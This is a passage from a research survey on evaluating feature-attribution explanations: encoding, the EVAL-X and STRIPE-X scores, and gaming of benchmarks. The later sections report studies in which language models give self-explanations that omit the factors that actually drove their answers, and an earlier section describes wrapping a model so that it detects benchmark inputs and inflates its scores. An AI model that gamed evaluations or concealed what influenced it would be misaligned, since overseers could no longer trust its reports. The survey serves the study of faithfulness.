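The second comparison gave the class-dependent methods the predicted class instead. The scores below are log-likelihoods averaged over the numbers of features shown, so higher (less negative) is better. SHAP means KernelSHAP, and SHAP-S is the version with a surrogate. IntGrad and SmoothGrad are two more gradient methods.

| Method | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
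|---|---|---|---|
| *Distribution-aware* | | | |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | failed to train |
| *Class-dependent* | | | |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not applicable |
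| IntGrad | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

Distribution-aware methods had the best score on the ECGs and the retinal images, while LIME and SHAP-S tied for best on the discharge notes. But REAL-X and Grad-CAM were nearly tied on the ECGs, and LIME and SHAP-S led SHAP-KL on the notes only within the margin of error. The fairest comparison is between SHAP-KL and SHAP-S, which differ only in how they value a subset. SHAP-KL was clearly better on the ECGs, and on CIFAR-10 it scored −1.008 against −1.461, but the two were close on the retinal images and the discharge notes.

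In theory, the best possible method for this score is distribution-aware. But SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL don't optimise the score itself, because picking the top few features is a discrete step that gradient-based training can't handle directly. They average over all subsets, whereas the score uses only the top-ranked ones.

The retinal results need particular caution. Giving all five disease grades equal probability would score −1.609 on the test images, better than half of the methods. One possible reason is that the group balanced the grades in the test images, although 73.5% of the full dataset was normal. A surrogate that had learned to expect mostly healthy eyes would do badly on the balanced images, especially with few features visible. Puli and colleagues later cited this experiment as a case where errors in the surrogate let partial inputs score higher than complete ones.

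Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods when the explainer would otherwise use the observed label. For predicted labels, they make no general recommendation and suggest testing the candidate methods on the model in question.

They also defend class-dependent methods for questions about one fixed class. A chemist with a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing may want to know which parts of a molecule make that outcome more likely, in order to design a better one. Evidence against that outcome is irrelevant to this question, and because the class is the same for every molecule, the choice of class cannot reveal any molecule's label. How best to evaluate such explanations is an open question, because a score that rewards matching the whole distribution measures something other than what the chemist wants to know.

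## Detecting encoding in REAL-X and in a language model

In 2024, Puli and colleagues defined two standards for judging whether a score reliably detects encoding, and proved that three existing scores each fail at least one.

### Weak and strong detection

A score weakly detects encoding if the explanations that reach its highest possible value never encode. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. Weak detection is enough for someone who can search all possible explanations for the best. It is less useful to someone choosing between two imperfect explanations, or looking for a short one, because the explanations available to them may all score below the maximum.

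ROAR and FRESH, a related method for text, fail both standards. In the form that Puli and colleagues analyse, the methods remove the selected features, ROAR by blanking them out and FRESH by deleting them, and measure how well a model can predict the label from the rest. They score an explanation higher when the prediction is worse.

The encoding explainer for the three coins, which shows whichever of a and b the label follows, is a counterexample. When c = 1, the label follows a, and removing a leaves b and c, which don't help predict the label. When c = 0, the label follows b, and removing b leaves a and c, which don't help either. The encoding explainer therefore gets the best possible score from both methods, although it hides c.

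EVAL-X uses the selected values instead. The 2024 paper computes the EVAL-X score as a mean log-likelihood, which is highest when the whole input is shown. To match that score, an explanation must show values that give the same prediction as the whole input in almost every case. Nothing else about the input can then improve the prediction, including the choice of features, which the explainer computes from that input. An explanation with the highest score therefore doesn't encode, so EVAL-X passes the weak standard.

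It fails the strong one. When the encoding explainer shows a coin, the evaluator gives the matching label a probability of 0.7, and that label is correct 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.9 log 0.7 + 0.1 log 0.3 = −0.441. Always showing c and always showing a don't encode, but they score lower, at log 0.5 = −0.693 and −0.611 respectively. Puli and colleagues prove that if the explanation can include only one coin, no explainer scores higher than the encoding one.

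### Gaming the score

A year earlier, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) had argued in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that EVAL-X could be gamed. They took a classifier's prediction for a film review and showed the EVAL-X evaluator the words in the review most typical of that prediction, whether or not the classifier had relied on them. The evaluator's accuracy was 83.7% with ten such words and 92.4% with a hundred, compared with 92.5% for the classifier with the full review.

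Their second trick was to query the evaluator and display any single word that made it return the desired label. With direct access to the evaluator, this trick matches the classifier's accuracy exactly.

Hsia and colleagues also gamed ERASER, a benchmark that tests a model on reviews with words removed. They wrapped the model in a program that recognised the altered reviews and changed the model's confidence on them. This raised one of the benchmark's scores for randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65 without reducing accuracy on complete reviews.

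Puli and colleagues answer that EVAL-X's resistance to encoding depends on the metric. Hsia and colleagues used accuracy and AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Accuracy doesn't reflect the evaluator's confidence. On the three coins, the evaluator guesses the same label whether it gives that label a probability of 0.7 or 0.9, so the encoding explainer reaches 90% accuracy, the same as the full input. Their log-likelihoods differ, at −0.441 for the encoding explainer and −0.325 for the full input. In the 2024 simulations, several encoding explanations tied with the best possible explanation on accuracy and AUROC, so EVAL-X isn't even a weak detector when scored with either metric.

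This is an admission that much of the criticism is right. The 2021 results on digits and X-rays were accuracies, and even the log-likelihood version scores an encoding explanation higher than a non-encoding one when the explanation has to be short.

### Subtracting a penalty

The group's own solution, STRIPE-X (strongly information-penalized evaluator), subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · E[ I(y ; Eᵥ | xᵥ = r) ].

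Here α sets the size of the penalty, and the average is over the explanations the method produces. The mutual information I measures how much someone who already knows the selected values would learn about the label by finding out whether the explainer selected v. The averaged term is zero if the method doesn't encode and positive if it does.

In the three-coin example, y = 1 with probability 0.7 when a = 1, which gives an entropy (uncertainty) of 0.611. Learning whether the explainer selected a changes that probability to 0.9 or 0.5. These two outcomes are equally likely, and their entropies of 0.325 and 0.693 average 0.509, so the information term is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102. The encoding explainer led the constant choice of c by 0.252, so the order reverses once α exceeds 0.252 / 0.102, or about 2.5. The table uses α = 20, as do all of the paper's experiments.

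| Coins shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X | Information term | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the coin the label follows | No | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Only the coin the label follows | Yes | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.476 |
| Always a | No | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| Always c | No | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

A non-encoding explanation cannot score below −0.693 here, which is the score for predicting the label with no features, because it incurs no penalty and the values it shows cannot make an ideal evaluator's predictions worse on average. A score below −0.693 therefore indicates encoding for any value of α.

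In practice, both terms need trained models. For the second, Puli and colleagues train a model to predict from the selected values whether the explainer would have picked those features, with and without the label as an input. If the label improves the prediction, the selection carries information about the label.

### Why REAL-X can still encode

The paper's image test has the same structure as the three coins. Each picture has coloured patches on the left and two animal photographs stacked on the right. If the colour is blue, the label depends on whether the upper animal is a dog, and if it is red, on whether the lower one is. Higher scores are better in every column.

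| Patches shown | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal the label follows | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal the label follows | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch whose prediction best matches the full one | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the likely label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

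ROAR scores two of the three encoding explainers as highly as the best explanation. EVAL-X scores the same two below the best explanation but above the explanation that always selects the lower animal. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explainers below both of those explanations.

Puli and colleagues then ran REAL-X, their group's 2021 explainer, with a limit of one patch. On every image in the dataset, it selected the animal that the label is based on and hid the colour. In simulations with five features and a limit of one, it did the equivalent on at least 80% of inputs.

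This seems to conflict with the 2026 results of Ellinson and colleagues, who found that REAL-X identified the switch feature every time. But in their tests REAL-X could select as many features as it needed, so it could select both the switch and the features that the switch made relevant.

Training on random masks prevents the selector and the predictor from learning a shared code, but encoding can occur without one. The selector still receives the whole input. When it can show only one feature, the best choice is the one that the label follows, and that choice reveals information about the hidden switch.

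A penalty on the number of features can have the same effect as a strict limit. In the three-coin example, showing c as a second coin improves the log-likelihood by 0.116. If the penalty λ for each feature is between 0.116 and 0.252, an ideal REAL-X selector will show exactly one coin and encode. REAL-X's perfect record therefore depends on the data and on the choice of λ.

Encoding doesn't require a trained explainer. People often use attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each part of its input, as explanations. Puli and colleagues construct a model whose highest attention weight always falls on the feature that the label follows, and never on the one that determines which feature that is.

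### How large the penalty must be

The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector requires α to be large enough. A sufficient value is I(y; x) / c, where I(y; x) is the information the whole input gives about the label, and c is any positive number smaller than the explanation's information term. As encoding gets weaker, c shrinks and the required α grows. The theorem shows that a suitable α exists for each pair of explanations, but not that one value works for all of them.

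Suppose an explainer of the three coins almost always shows coin a, but in a random 1% of cases it shows whichever coin the label follows. Its information term is only about 0.0004, so α would have to exceed about 190 for it to score lower than an explainer that always shows coin c. With α = 20, it scores −0.62, which is still higher.

That ranking seems reasonable, since the explainer hardly encodes and c alone is useless. Requiring strong detection is more questionable in the opposite case, because always choosing c must then outrank an explainer that always shows the right coin, even though c alone leaves a reader guessing. Reporting the two terms separately would avoid this problem. The information term shows whether an explanation encodes, EVAL-X shows how well its values predict, and users could decide how to weigh them.

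A large α also magnifies errors in the estimates. In the image test, the best explanation should have had no penalty but received one of 0.04. The penalty for the explainer that shows only the relevant animal was probably too small, and by a larger amount. Its penalty of 0.46 implies an information term of 0.023, but a value of around 0.1 would be expected because the EVAL-X scores in this test are close to those for the coins. With α = 5, twice the value needed for the coins, this encoding explainer would still have outranked the constant choice of the lower animal.

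Errors in the evaluator can also raise the EVAL-X term. In an example from Puli and colleagues, the evaluator wrongly assigns probability 1 to one label when given one irrelevant feature, and to the other label when given another. An explainer that chooses between these two features according to the label gets a perfect EVAL-X score. STRIPE-X should still penalize this explainer because its choice of feature reveals the label, but only if the model used to compute the penalty is accurate.

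Explanations can also mislead in ways other than encoding. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect cases in which feature attribution and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. They recommend comparing any finding with the result of the same method on a randomised copy of the network.

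### Llama 3 and the reversed adjectives

The last experiment in the 2024 paper tested explanations that a language model wrote about its own answers. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial film reviews of the form "My day was [adjective] and the movie was [adjective]". Each review ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending works like the coin c because it determines which adjective describes the film.

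The group asked Meta's Llama 3 to judge whether each review was positive or negative and to explain its answer by selecting words from the review. The prompt included two worked examples and told the model to "include all the words that you looked at". Following this instruction should have prevented encoding, because the explanation would then have included the ending.

In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film and left out the ending. For a review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" movie, it selected "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it", and "resplendent" when the ending swapped what the two adjectives described. A reader of these explanations would conclude that only the adjectives matter.

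The explanations had an EVAL-X score of −0.497 and an information term of 0.114, which give a STRIPE-X score of −2.78. This is far below the threshold of −0.69, and any α above about 1.7 would have put the score below it. The group calculated these figures for the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of the reviews.

The result shows that a model can encode while doing the task correctly, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The task was built to have a deciding sentence, and Llama 3 is now an old model. The prompt also asked for "as few words as possible", which conflicts with listing every word used. Some omissions may be due to that request more than to an inability to report what mattered. The authors suggest that searching over prompts, or further training guided by STRIPE-X, might produce explanations that don't encode.

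### Newer models and explanations in prose

Language models' explanations are usually text they generate, which the 2024 definition doesn't cover. Puli and colleagues note that such text can also encode a prediction, but leave extending their standards to it for later work. Other researchers have added something to the prompt, then checked whether it changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. These tests measure omission, which is related to encoding but distinct from it.

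Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tested two small models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In their example, a model answers a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" could change the answer from being helpful to taking credit, in which case a faithful explanation would mention the word.

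Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether an addition changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) points out that a model cannot do well on this measure by listing every word, because it has to mention influential words more often than others. Before training, the correlation was close to zero. Rewarding the models for mentioning an addition only when it had mattered raised the correlation to between 0.40 and 0.66, depending on the model and the kind of addition. Part of this gain may not reflect better disclosure, because Cheah and colleagues identified the influential additions before training and did not update the list as the models changed.

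With a different form of training, the models learned to predict, when asked directly, whether an addition had changed their answer, but they still did not mention it in their explanations.

Models that reason in writing before they answer often mention an influence in their reasoning but leave it out of the reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced an open-weight model's answer. The hint was missing from the reply in 67% of these cases, but from the reasoning in only 12%. The test counted keywords, so a mention doesn't prove that the model recognised the hint's effect.

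Whether a model discloses an influence also depends on what the influence is. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into models' reasoning and found that most models rarely acknowledged the effect. Qwen3-235B did so for about 71% of plausible hints but only 18% of extreme ones. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested stronger models (GPT-5.5, o3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and found that they too gave reasons that left out some factors that had substantially changed their decisions.

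Some researchers do not accept such tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing methods for measuring faithfulness are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves, though it also doubts that these explanations are faithful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that inserting random words often produces unnatural questions. They instead tested whether a model's explanation helps another model predict how the first will answer a similar, realistic question.

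By this measure, the explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that other models lack.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.
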